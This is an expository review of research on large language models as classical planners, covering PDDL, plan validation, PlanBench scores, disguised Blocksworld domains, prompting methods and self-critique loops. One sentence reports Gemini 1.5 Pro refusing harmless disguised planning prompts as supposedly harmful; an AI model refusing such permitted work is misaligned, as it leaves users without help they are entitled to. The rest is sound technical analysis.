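# Large language models as symbolic planners: what prompting achieves and how much data trained planners need

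## What a symbolic plan is and how one is checked

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planning program receives a formal description of a situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. For example, a plan might specify which truck carries which package where, or the order in which a lift stops at its floors. Because the description and the plan are both formal, a second program can check the plan without human judgment.

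That makes planning a convenient test for large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-4 and an older GPT-3 model on small block-stacking problems, and most of the plans they produced were invalid. Later models did much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the best LLM it tested solved slightly more problems than the winners of the International Planning Competition, the field's recurring contest. Both papers tested general-purpose models by simply asking them for a plan. Other researchers train models on example plans and study how many examples are needed. All of this research defines and checks plans in the same way.

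### States, actions and goals

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver for a robot that had to find its way around and rearrange objects. Planning researchers still use its scheme, with small changes, to define planning problems. In a current version, from *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2026), a planning problem consists of objects, predicates, actions, an initial state and a goal.

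A domain is the set of rules for one kind of world, and a problem is one exercise within it. In Blocksworld, the standard toy domain, the objects are blocks. The predicates are the properties and relations that matter: one block is *on* another, a block is *ontable*, a block is *clear* because nothing lies on top of it, the hand is *holding* a block, or the hand is empty. Filling in a predicate with particular objects gives a fact, such as on(C, A). A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. The goal is also a set of facts, usually an incomplete one, and any state that contains all of them counts as a success.

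Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true (the add list) and a list of facts it makes false (the delete list). *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a test of reasoning about actions, sets out the four Blocksworld actions in full. In this domain, every action deletes exactly its own preconditions, so one column can list both.

| Action | Preconditions, which the action also deletes | Add list |
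|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

Other domains are less tidy. Driving a truck between two cities requires a road between them, and the road is still there afterwards.

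Write pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the three lists of an action a. The action is permitted in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if all its preconditions are among the facts that hold. Applying it then gives the next state:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The transition function removes the facts on an action's delete list from the current state, then adds the facts on its add list.

Anything on neither list stays as it was. This convention was the main point of Nilsson and Fikes's 1970 design. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for each thing an action leaves unchanged, such as the position of the boxes when the robot moves, and it might have to prove after every move that a given box had not shifted. The convention suits a world in which only the planner's actions change anything, each action always has the same result, and the initial state is fully known. Planning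 under these assumptions is called "classical" planning. It is much narrower than planning in the ordinary sense because it leaves out events such as a truck breaking down, which can make a valid plan fail.

### A worked problem

Take three blocks. C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, or {on(A, B), on(B, C)}. A six-action plan reaches it:

| Step | Action | Facts that hold afterwards |
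|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial state) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 1 | unstack(C, A) | holding(C), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B) |
| 2 | put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | holding(B), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C) |
| 4 | stack(B, C) | on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
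| 5 | pick-up(A) | holding(A), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(B) |
| 6 | stack(A, B) | on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

In the first row, unstacking C from A requires on(C, A), clear(C) and handempty, and the initial state contains all three. The action deletes them and adds holding(C) and clear(A). It neither adds nor deletes ontable(A), ontable(B) or clear(B), so those facts carry over. Each later row follows in the same way, and the last state contains both goal facts.

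Now suppose that a plan opens with pick-up(A), since A has to end up on B. The action requires clear(A), ontable(A) and handempty. The initial state contains ontable(A) and handempty but not clear(A), because C is on A. The action is therefore not permitted and the transition function gives no next state, so the plan is invalid whatever actions follow.

A plan can also go wrong when every action in it is permitted. For example, a planner could unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack A on B. Half the goal now holds, but B is still on the table with A on top of it, and the planner has to take A off again before it can put B on C. Even a three-block problem can require some looking ahead, because achieving one half of the goal can block the other.

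*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if every action is permitted in the state in which it occurs. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. The paper supports checking every step because a run can reach the goal after an illegal move, and a test of the outcome alone will count that run as a success.

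### PDDL and the validator

Planning programs need the problem in a notation that they can read. The usual one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wrote for a planning competition so that different programs could compete on identical problems. They meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out any advice on how to solve anything. A domain file holds the predicates and actions. A problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here are the pick-up action and the whole of the three-block problem:

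```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))

(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects A B C - block)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
         (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
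```

PDDL has no separate delete list. An effect of the form (not ...) does the same job.

A validator takes these two files and a proposed plan. As in the table above, it applies the actions one at a time, checking the preconditions before each, and compares the last state with the goal. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox first built for the third International Planning Competition, where the entrants produced several thousand plans, far too many to check by hand (*VAL*, 2004). In its simplest mode, VAL reports only whether the plan is valid. It can also identify the action that failed and the condition that would have to hold. For the plan that opens with pick-up(A), that condition is clear(A). VAL does not choose an action to make the condition true, because in the worst case that is as hard as planning from scratch.

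The validator itself has to be trusted. Howey and colleagues point out that a proof of a planner's correctness is only as good as its author's reading of PDDL, and that a shared validator at least checks every planner's output against the same reading. Abdulaziz and Lammich formally verified a validator in 2018 with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, according to *LeanPlan* (2026), a paper on machine-checked proofs in planning. PDDL leaves little room for dispute in domains like Blocksworld, where actions only add and delete facts. The hard cases involve actions that take time and quantities that change continuously.

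Before a validator can check an LLM's plan, the model's text has to be turned into a list of formal actions. Valmeekam and colleagues told their models to put each action on its own line, matched the lines against templates, and marked the answer wrong if no plan could reasonably be extracted. An LLM's score therefore partly reflects how well it keeps to a format. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues count such "malformed" answers separately from plans that violate a precondition and from plans that run to the end without reaching the goal, which is more informative than a single failure rate.

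### Any valid plan, or the shortest one

The shortest plan for the three-block problem has six actions. C has to move because A is under it, A and B have to move because the goal places each of them on another block, and every move takes two actions. But a longer plan can also be valid. Stacking A on B too early, taking A off, putting B on C and then putting A back brings the plan to ten actions, and VAL will still accept it.

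Optimal planning asks for a plan of minimum length, or of minimum cost where actions have different costs. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, although shorter ones are usually preferable. LLM studies mostly use the satisficing standard, under which a plan can differ from the reference solution and still be correct. In one example from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It wrote six actions where the reference solution had four, because it also lifted the red block off a blue one unnecessarily. The plan was valid, so it counted as a success, though a word-for-word comparison with the reference would have failed it.

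Coverage is the number or share of test problems for which a system produces a valid plan. Most of the comparisons between LLMs and planners compare coverage. Plan length is a separate measure. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues divide the length of the shortest plan by the length of the submitted plan, so the ten-action plan above would score 0.6.

### What a planner guarantees

A classical planner, such as Fast Downward or LAMA, finds plans by search, without learning from examples. It starts from the initial state, works out which actions are permitted and which states they lead to, and continues from those states until it reaches one that contains the goal. Search is difficult because there can be so many states. Three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states, but ten blocks can be arranged on the table in almost 59 million ways. Planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how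 far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to look at first.

Search of this kind is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid, because it chains together only permitted actions and stops only at a goal state. It can also be complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. If the goal is to have A on B and B on A at the same time, a complete planner can search all 22 states and establish that the task is impossible. Completeness assumes enough time and memory, though, and experiments limit both. Corrêa and colleagues allowed their planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB per problem, and none of the three solved every problem.

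An LLM guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. It writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far, and this procedure doesn't rule out actions whose preconditions fail. To ensure soundness, Corrêa and colleagues run every LLM plan through VAL and discard the ones that fail, so the model and the validator together never deliver an invalid plan. This doesn't provide completeness, because if the model produces no valid plan, the user still doesn't know whether one exists. LLMs have also been poor at recognising unsolvable tasks so far. Across the four LLMs that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, the systems recognised an unsolvable task in under 10% of the attempts.

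### Two ways to get a plan from a language model

The simpler way is to prompt a general-purpose LLM. The researcher puts the problem into the input text and leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training has fixed) unchanged. The prompt that Corrêa and colleagues used contains the PDDL domain and problem files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. In their setup, the model gets one attempt and no tools. Other researchers describe the same problem in ordinary English.

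The alternative is a trained planner, a model whose weights are fitted to example problems and their plans. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), for instance, uses 4,000 training problems per domain. Fritzsche and colleagues train small models from scratch on only planning data, whereas other trained planners start from an existing language model.

It is unfair to the trained planner to compare its 4,000 training examples with zero for prompting. "No examples" means only that the experimenters supplied none, and a general-purpose LLM has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, quite possibly including PDDL files and Blocksworld solutions. The number of examples per domain is a meaningful measure for trained planners, provided one also considers what the model had learned before and how hard the test problems were.

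One test of what a model has learned is obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary or misleading ones but keeps its structure. In the "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, pick-up is renamed *attack*, put-down is *succumb*, unstack is *feast* and stack is *overcome*, so the first step of the plan above becomes "feast C from A". Renaming does not affect a classical planner, so a drop in an LLM's coverage suggests that the model was relying on the words' usual meanings.

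The other kind of test, used mainly for trained planners, varies the size of the problems. Interpolation means testing on new problems within the range of sizes seen in training, and extrapolation means testing on larger ones. For example, *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* trains on plans of 3 to 16 actions and includes a test set with plans of 17 to 32. A model can do well at interpolation by learning patterns that hold only for small problems, so success at extrapolation is better evidence that it has learned a general method.

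## The first PlanBench studies: GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Blocksworld

The claim that LLMs cannot plan originated mostly with Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University. In 2022 other researchers were reporting that LLMs could reason, based on tests such as arithmetic word problems and yes/no questions. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, objected that such tests need only shallow reasoning. They built a harder set of tests, which they later named PlanBench, on the kind of domain that planning competitions use, and tried it first on GPT-3. The group released a follow-up, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, in February 2023 and added GPT-4 later that year. The February version described its results as "confirming that LLMs can't plan in autonomous mode", meaning without help from another program or a person.

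### From PDDL to a prompt and back

Most of the tests used Blocksworld. A program generated each problem in PDDL, with three to five coloured blocks, and a translator turned it into English using one template for each predicate and each action. For example, a fact of the form on(x, y) became "the blue block is on top of the orange block".

Every prompt began with the domain's four actions and the restrictions on them. A one-shot prompt then gave one solved problem, while a zero-shot prompt gave none. The prompt ended with the new problem, and the model had to continue the text with a plan. The group converted the continuation back into PDDL actions and ran VAL on the result. For some prompts, they skipped the translation and gave the model PDDL directly. Each model had one attempt per problem, at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely continuation every time.

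The Blocksworld set has 600 problems. Their shortest plans range from 2 to 16 actions, and most have eight or fewer, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). Rebuilding a five-block tower takes 16 actions when the bottom block stays where it is but a different block has to go directly on top of it. The other four blocks must all come off before the new tower can start, so each of them moves twice, at two actions a move. These problems are tiny for a search program. Five blocks and a hand have only 866 possible states, and Fast Downward found the shortest plans in 0.149 seconds on average.

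### The scores

The later version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* has the fullest results. This table gives the number of valid plans out of 600 for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English, zero-shot | 210 (35.0%) | 8 (1.3%) |
| English, one-shot | 206 (34.3%) | 37 (6.2%) |
| English, one-shot with state tracking | 214 (35.7%) | not tested |
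| PDDL, zero-shot | 106 (17.7%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| PDDL, one-shot | 75 (12.5%) | 12 (2.0%) |

The group tested the older models only on the English one-shot prompt. GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems. Instruct-GPT3, a version further trained to follow instructions, solved 41, and its successor Instruct-GPT3.5 solved 54, more than ChatGPT did. BLOOM, an open model, solved 4 of 250. Neither GPT-3 nor Instruct-GPT3 solved any problems with five blocks.

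GPT-4's score depended heavily on the notation. It solved half as many problems in PDDL as in English when it had no example, and even fewer with one, although the PDDL files are complete and leave less room for misreading. Any single percentage for GPT-4 therefore belongs to the model and the prompt together. The state-tracking prompt was an early form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working. The example in the prompt spelled out the state before each action, the reason why the action was permitted and the state afterwards, and the model had to do the same. This brought GPT-4 eight more problems than the plain one-shot prompt, which could easily be chance. (Later experiments tested chain-of-thought prompts more thoroughly.)

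The group also wrote 200 problems in Logistics, a domain in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 28 of them, whether they were written in English or in PDDL. Without one, it solved 15 in English and 11 in PDDL. The paper's abstract gives GPT-4's average as about 12% "across the domains", but the average is that low only if it includes the disguised versions of Blocksworld, called Mystery Blocksworld, which I discuss below.

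Some of the other PlanBench tests required no planning. In one, the new problem was identical to the solved example except that the goal facts came in a different order, so a model could succeed by copying the plan. GPT-3 succeeded in 460 of 600 cases. In a harder variant, the new goal listed extra facts that the example plan already brings about, and GPT-3 succeeded in only 122. In the case that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-3 copied the four correct actions and then went on to unstack a red block that was on the table. Instruct-GPT3's accuracy also dropped sharply when the group took problems it had solved and swapped in a different example plan. These results are fairly direct evidence that GPT-3 and Instruct-GPT3 were imitating the examples.

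### People, and a fine-tuned GPT-3

To check that the problems were as easy as they looked, the group gave one problem each to 50 people recruited through the site Prolific. Thirty-nine (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were also as short as possible, although the group had not asked for the shortest plan. The other 11 plans all contained an action that was not permitted.

With 50 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%, but even 65% is far above GPT-4's 34%. The participants saw the same rules and one worked example, as in the one-shot prompt, but the conditions were not quite equal. Participants could earn a bonus for a valid plan, the instructions recommended pen and paper, and after writing their plan they entered it by choosing actions from a list. They could track the state by sketching the blocks after each move, while GPT-4 had to track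 it in text, if it did so at all.

The group also fine-tuned GPT-3, which means training it further on examples of the task. They used 1,000 new Blocksworld problems with their plans, kept a fifth of them for validation, and used OpenAI's default settings. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, or 20%. The group concluded that fine-tuning had "a limited impact". The final score was low, but this description understates the improvement, since GPT-3 had solved only 6 problems before. The February version reported 82 of 500 for plan generation and 110 of 500 for finding a shortest plan. The second score is oddly high, because every shortest plan is also a valid plan, and this suggests that a difference of several percentage points could come from the prompt or from chance. One training run with one model and one quantity of data can't establish how well trained planners work.

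None of these scores describes a current model. The group ran GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, and the other models are older. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 376 of the same 600 problems zero-shot, and that OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before it answers, solved nearly all of them. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) still cited PlanBench for the statement that "frontier models" solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems, which was already wrong for GPT-4 on Blocksworld in 2023.

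### What was wrong with GPT-4's plans

The group rechecked GPT-4's plans under looser rules to see how serious the failures were. One relaxation ignores the delete lists, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. Another ignores the preconditions, so every action is permitted.

In the three-block problem from the previous section, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The plan pick-up(A), stack(A, B), pick-up(B), stack(B, C) fails under the real rules, because C is on top of A at the first step and A is on top of B at the third. With both relaxations the plan passes, because the two stack actions add the two goal facts and nothing removes them.

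Even under this very lenient test, about 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans failed. In Blocksworld, only stack(x, y) can make on(x, y) true, so a plan that fails this test has, in effect, never put some block where the goal requires it. This is closer to misreading the task than to failing to look ahead or keep track of the state. With the English prompts, roughly another quarter of the plans made the right placements but broke the rules along the way.

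The group found no clear tendency for GPT-4 to do better on problems with shorter solutions. Their explanation was that an LLM predicts the next piece of text whether the problem is easy or hard. The earlier models' results fit this explanation less well, since every valid plan from GPT-3 and Instruct-GPT3 had eight actions or fewer, although some of their attempts had as many as 18.

### Mystery Blocksworld

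Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains into the planning competition in 1998, to check that the entrants did not depend on knowledge of particular domains. Kambhampati's group did the same to Blocksworld for LLMs and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. The "deceptive" version uses real words with unrelated meanings. Besides the action names *attack*, *succumb*, *feast* and *overcome*, it turns *on* into *craves*, *clear* into *province*, *ontable* into *planet*, *handempty* into *harmony* and *holding* into *pain*. A goal of having C on A becomes "object c craves object a". The "randomized" version uses strings such as 1jpkithdyjmlikck instead. These are GPT-4's valid plans out of 600:

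| Prompt | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, zero-shot | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one-shot | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one-shot with state tracking | 214 | 54 | not tested |
| PDDL, zero-shot | 106 | 3 | not tested |
| PDDL, one-shot | 75 | 17 | not tested |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the disguised problems in English and one in PDDL. Instruct-GPT3 solved 14 with deceptive names.

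A classical planner would have scored the same with any of these names. GPT-4's score fell sharply, so the model must have relied partly on the familiar words and not only on the stated rules. The group went further and wrote that the models' successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning".

The words almost certainly contributed. It is less clear whether GPT-4 was therefore not reasoning, because the disguise could have disrupted other things. For example, the English prompts differ in more than their names. The ordinary version explains the rules in fluent sentences and defines what it means for a block to be clear, whereas the Mystery version lists, for each action, which facts must be true and which become true or false. This can't be the main cause, since only the names change in the PDDL prompts and GPT-4 still fell from 106 to 3. But it does mean that the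 English comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

Misleading words can also trigger responses that have little to do with planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery prompts on the grounds that doing so would be harmful, and GPT-3.5 mostly replied that the problem had no solution. Random strings avoid these associations, but the model must then copy each sixteen-character string exactly and keep several of them distinct.

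Another possibility is that GPT-4 could plan but couldn't decode the vocabulary. The group tested this by adding to the prompt a translation of the vocabulary into ordinary Blocksworld terms. A model that could combine translating with planning should have come close to its score on ordinary Blocksworld, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. This result supports the group's interpretation for GPT-4.

One of its state-tracking answers does too. In this problem A is on B, D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. GPT-4 correctly wrote out the initial state and then chose to *attack* D. *Attack* is the disguised form of pick-up, which is permitted only for a block on the table. GPT-4 justified the move by saying that D was a *planet*, meaning on the table, though the state it had just written out did not include this. Its one-shot answers to the same problem, with deceptive and with random names, also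 try to pick up D from on top of C. The ordinary words "pick up" and "unstack" help to distinguish the two actions, but in the disguised versions only the rules distinguish them, and GPT-4 did not apply those rules. This is only one problem, however, and state tracking roughly doubled GPT-4's score on the deceptive version, from 26 to 54. A gain of that size is unlikely to be chance, although the group played it down as no significant improvement.

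These scores have no human baseline, because the participants saw only the ordinary names. Some of them would presumably have struggled with renamed relations, such as one object craving another.

Debnath and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the experiment in 2026. They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens, changing nothing else. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. The model never refused, and the additional failures were malformed actions and actions that were not permitted. So names matter even when the problems and the layout stay fixed. Part of the loss may come from copying errors, though, because an action name that did not belong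 to the renamed domain counted as a failure.

Qwen produced valid plans for 16 of 40 problems with no familiar predicate or action names, while GPT-4 had produced none in its own test. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with only 40 problems, and the two scores are not directly comparable because the test problems were different and some were very easy. Still, familiar names can't have been the only source of Qwen's success.

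A model trained on Blocksworld examples depended even more on names. The fine-tuned planner in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* produced no executable plans for disguised Blocksworld, let alone valid ones, and tended to answer with the original actions as if the new rules were not there. Later general-purpose models came to depend less on names. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 20 competition problems with ordinary names and none with disguised ones, whereas GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with disguised ones. The near-total collapse under renaming was therefore specific to GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

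### Giving the plans to a planner or a person

An invalid plan may still be a useful draft. To test this, the group passed the LLMs' plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a "seed" plan and repairs its flaws one by one until the plan is valid. For comparison, they also started LPG from an empty plan and from a random plan of the same length as the LLM's. The table gives the average number of search steps LPG needed.

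| Domain | Empty seed | Random seed | GPT-4 seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld (deceptive) | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

Instruct-GPT3's plans helped much less, at 14.5 steps in Blocksworld.

GPT-4's plans clearly contained useful information in the two domains with ordinary names, but the Blocksworld average makes the invalid ones look more useful than they were. About a third of the seeds were already valid. If LPG needed no steps for those, the remaining seeds took about 13.5 steps each, only slightly fewer than an empty seed. Logistics is better evidence that invalid plans helped, because few of GPT-4's plans there were valid. On the same assumption, the invalid ones reduced the search from 77.5 steps to about 60. With deceptive names, GPT-4's plans were no better than an empty seed.

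LPG took fewer search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, but it ended with longer plans than it did from an empty seed, with 10.8 actions against 8.5 in Blocksworld and 32.2 against 23.7 in Logistics. Fewer search steps also do not mean less time once the call to the LLM is included. On problems that Fast Downward solves in a fraction of a second, the experiment is more useful for measuring the quality of GPT-4's drafts than for planning.

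The group had more success when it sent VAL's error messages back to GPT-4. It also showed GPT-4's plans to people, which did not help them. Of the 49 participants who worked alone, 39 produced a valid plan, compared with 33 of the 48 who saw GPT-4's suggestion first. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the suggestions may have done no harm. Three participants believed a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their own plan.

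## Better prompts, self-checking and outside checkers

GPT-4's low PlanBench scores might have come from bad prompts, and the prompt certainly affected scores. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, gave the same 600 Blocksworld problems to newer models. Most did worse with a solved example in the prompt than without one. Claude 3 Opus fell from 59% to 48%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 40% to 23%.

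The best notation also differed between models. GPT-4 had done better in English than in PDDL. But in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 18% of PlanBench's four-block problems in English and 36% in PDDL. Gemini's results also improved when they replaced the cue "My plan is as follows" with a request for plain text without formatting.

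A score from one prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. It is harder to establish whether a better prompt can give a model a method that works on problems unlike the examples in the prompt.

### Chain-of-thought prompts and taller towers

Chain-of-thought prompts usually include solved examples with the working shown. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether working shown on small problems carries over to larger ones. Their main test used "table-to-stack" problems, in which every block starts on the table and must be stacked into a single tower in a given order. These problems require no search, because the model only has to pick up the second block from the bottom, stack it on the first, and continue upwards. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, so three blocks take 4 and twenty take 38. The worked stacking examples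 had towers of two or three blocks, and the test towers had three to twenty.

The prompts ranged from very general advice to instructions for this one kind of problem. The table gives the share of 261 table-to-stack problems that each model solved.

| Prompt | What it contains besides the rules and the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
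| Zero-shot chain of thought | The phrase "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General examples | Solved Blocksworld problems, no working | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| State tracking | For each action, the state before it, why it is permitted, and the state after it | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | Worked examples of putting every block on the table and then rebuilding | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
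| Table-to-stack examples | Solved table-to-stack problems, no working | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | Worked examples of building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

An even narrower prompt covered only towers in alphabetical order, where the model just has to add the next letter.

A worked-out algorithm for Blocksworld helped a great deal, but general advice barely helped. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples, whereas Fast Downward solved every problem. The paper reports no benefit from prompting beyond "a handful of blocks", so the percentages above depend heavily on how many tall towers the test set contains.

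The group concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned a procedure. I think the evidence for this is mixed. The group writes that only the most specific prompt keeps anything close to the full gain, but their own table doesn't support this. The universal algorithm prompt brought GPT-4 to 51%, not far below the stacking prompt, and did better than the stacking prompt on Claude. Its examples start from blocks already stacked, so they look quite different from the test problems. The models must have carried over something more general than the surface form of the examples.

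Another, less damaging explanation for the decline with height is that the model follows the right procedure but occasionally slips. If it gets each action right 98% of the time, it will get a 38-action plan right only 46% of the time (0.98^38). The group tested this idea on arithmetic. Five models solved all 118 one-step calculations with one-digit numbers and one-digit answers, yet GPT-4 Turbo, with worked examples in the prompt, solved only half of a set of longer expressions built from such steps. This result doesn't quite rule out accumulating errors, though the group thought it did. A step inside a long expression also requires finding the right pair of brackets and copying everything else correctly, and the one-step calculations test neither.

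Voting did not solve the problem either. The group sampled five plans for each problem and kept the most common one, a method called self-consistency. With the stacking prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude's hardly changed. Most prompts produced five different plans, so no plan had a majority.

### Examples of search, and hundreds of examples

In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) made one of the strongest claims for prompting. They argued that chain-of-thought examples are the wrong kind for planning because they never include a wrong turn. Their method, AoT+, extends the earlier Algorithm of Thoughts and uses a prompt that demonstrates a search. To build an example, they take one successful attempt at a problem and four failed ones, jump at random between states from the failed attempts, and finish with the steps that reach the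 goal. The examples also include the full state from time to time under a label, so that the model can return to it without working it out again.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. LLM-Modulo is a rival method that sends plans to an outside validator.

| Model | Blocksworld: chain of thought | Blocksworld: AoT+ | Blocksworld: LLM-Modulo | Logistics: chain of thought | Logistics: AoT+ | Logistics: LLM-Modulo |
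|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 82 | 82 | 14 | 80 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 73 | 48 | 16 | 70 | 56 |
| Claude | 43 | 82 | 19 | 27 | 53 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 25 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 75 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

These large gains came from a single query with no outside help, which suggests that much of GPT-4's early failure on small problems did come from the prompt. The smallest LLaMA model gained almost nothing in Blocksworld, so the prompt seems to help only fairly capable models. Sel and colleagues say that AoT+ surpasses human performance, but the human figure of 78% is too imprecise to distinguish from AoT+'s 82%.

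A simpler approach is to put many more solved problems in the prompt, without any working. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues tried this with up to several hundred examples. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% with one example and about 48% with 40, after which more examples didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo rose from almost zero to 43% with 200 examples. I suspect the examples mostly taught it what kind of answer to give, because it had solved 40% of the PlanBench problems with no example at all, though those problems were somewhat smaller. In Mini-Grid, where a robot moves through rooms and collects keys, Gemini reached 77% with 400 examples.

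The two sides used different kinds of problems. Sel and colleagues closely followed PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, but often require some looking ahead. The tower problems require no looking ahead, but they need up to 38 actions, far more than any example in the prompt. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so the accuracy AoT+ gained on small problems is little evidence of how well it would work on large ones.

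Bohnet, Nova and colleagues included a limited test of problem size. With 70 examples of three to seven blocks in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 46% of new problems in that range and 36% of problems with eight or nine blocks. With 70 examples of eight or nine blocks instead, it solved only 18% of new problems of that size. If the model were simply matching new problems to similar examples, the larger examples should have helped more.

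### When the model checks its own plan

Another proposal was to let the model find its own mistakes. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested this with GPT-4 in both roles:

1. GPT-4 receives a problem and writes a plan.
2. A separate prompt gives GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan, and asks whether the plan is valid.
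3. If GPT-4 approves the plan, the loop stops and returns it.
4. If not, the program adds the plan and the criticism to the first prompt, and GPT-4 tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-4 alone solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems, and the self-critique loop solved 55. When VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic, the loop solved 88. The paper's abstract says that self-critique "appears to diminish" performance, but this is true only in comparison with VAL.

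GPT-4 gained so little because it approved too many bad plans. It approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. As a result, 41% of the 92 plans it approved were invalid.

The figure of 38 out of 45 exaggerates how often GPT-4 misjudges a plan, because the loop stops at the first approval and so collects the misjudged ones. In a follow-up, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans. It approved 19% of the invalid plans and rejected 15% of the valid ones. But even a 19% error rate does a lot of damage in a loop. Suppose that the critic approves an invalid plan with probability q and that the model keeps writing invalid plans. If the critic's errors are independent, the chance that the loop has stopped on a bad plan within k rounds is

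1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.19, that is 65% after five rounds and 96% after fifteen.

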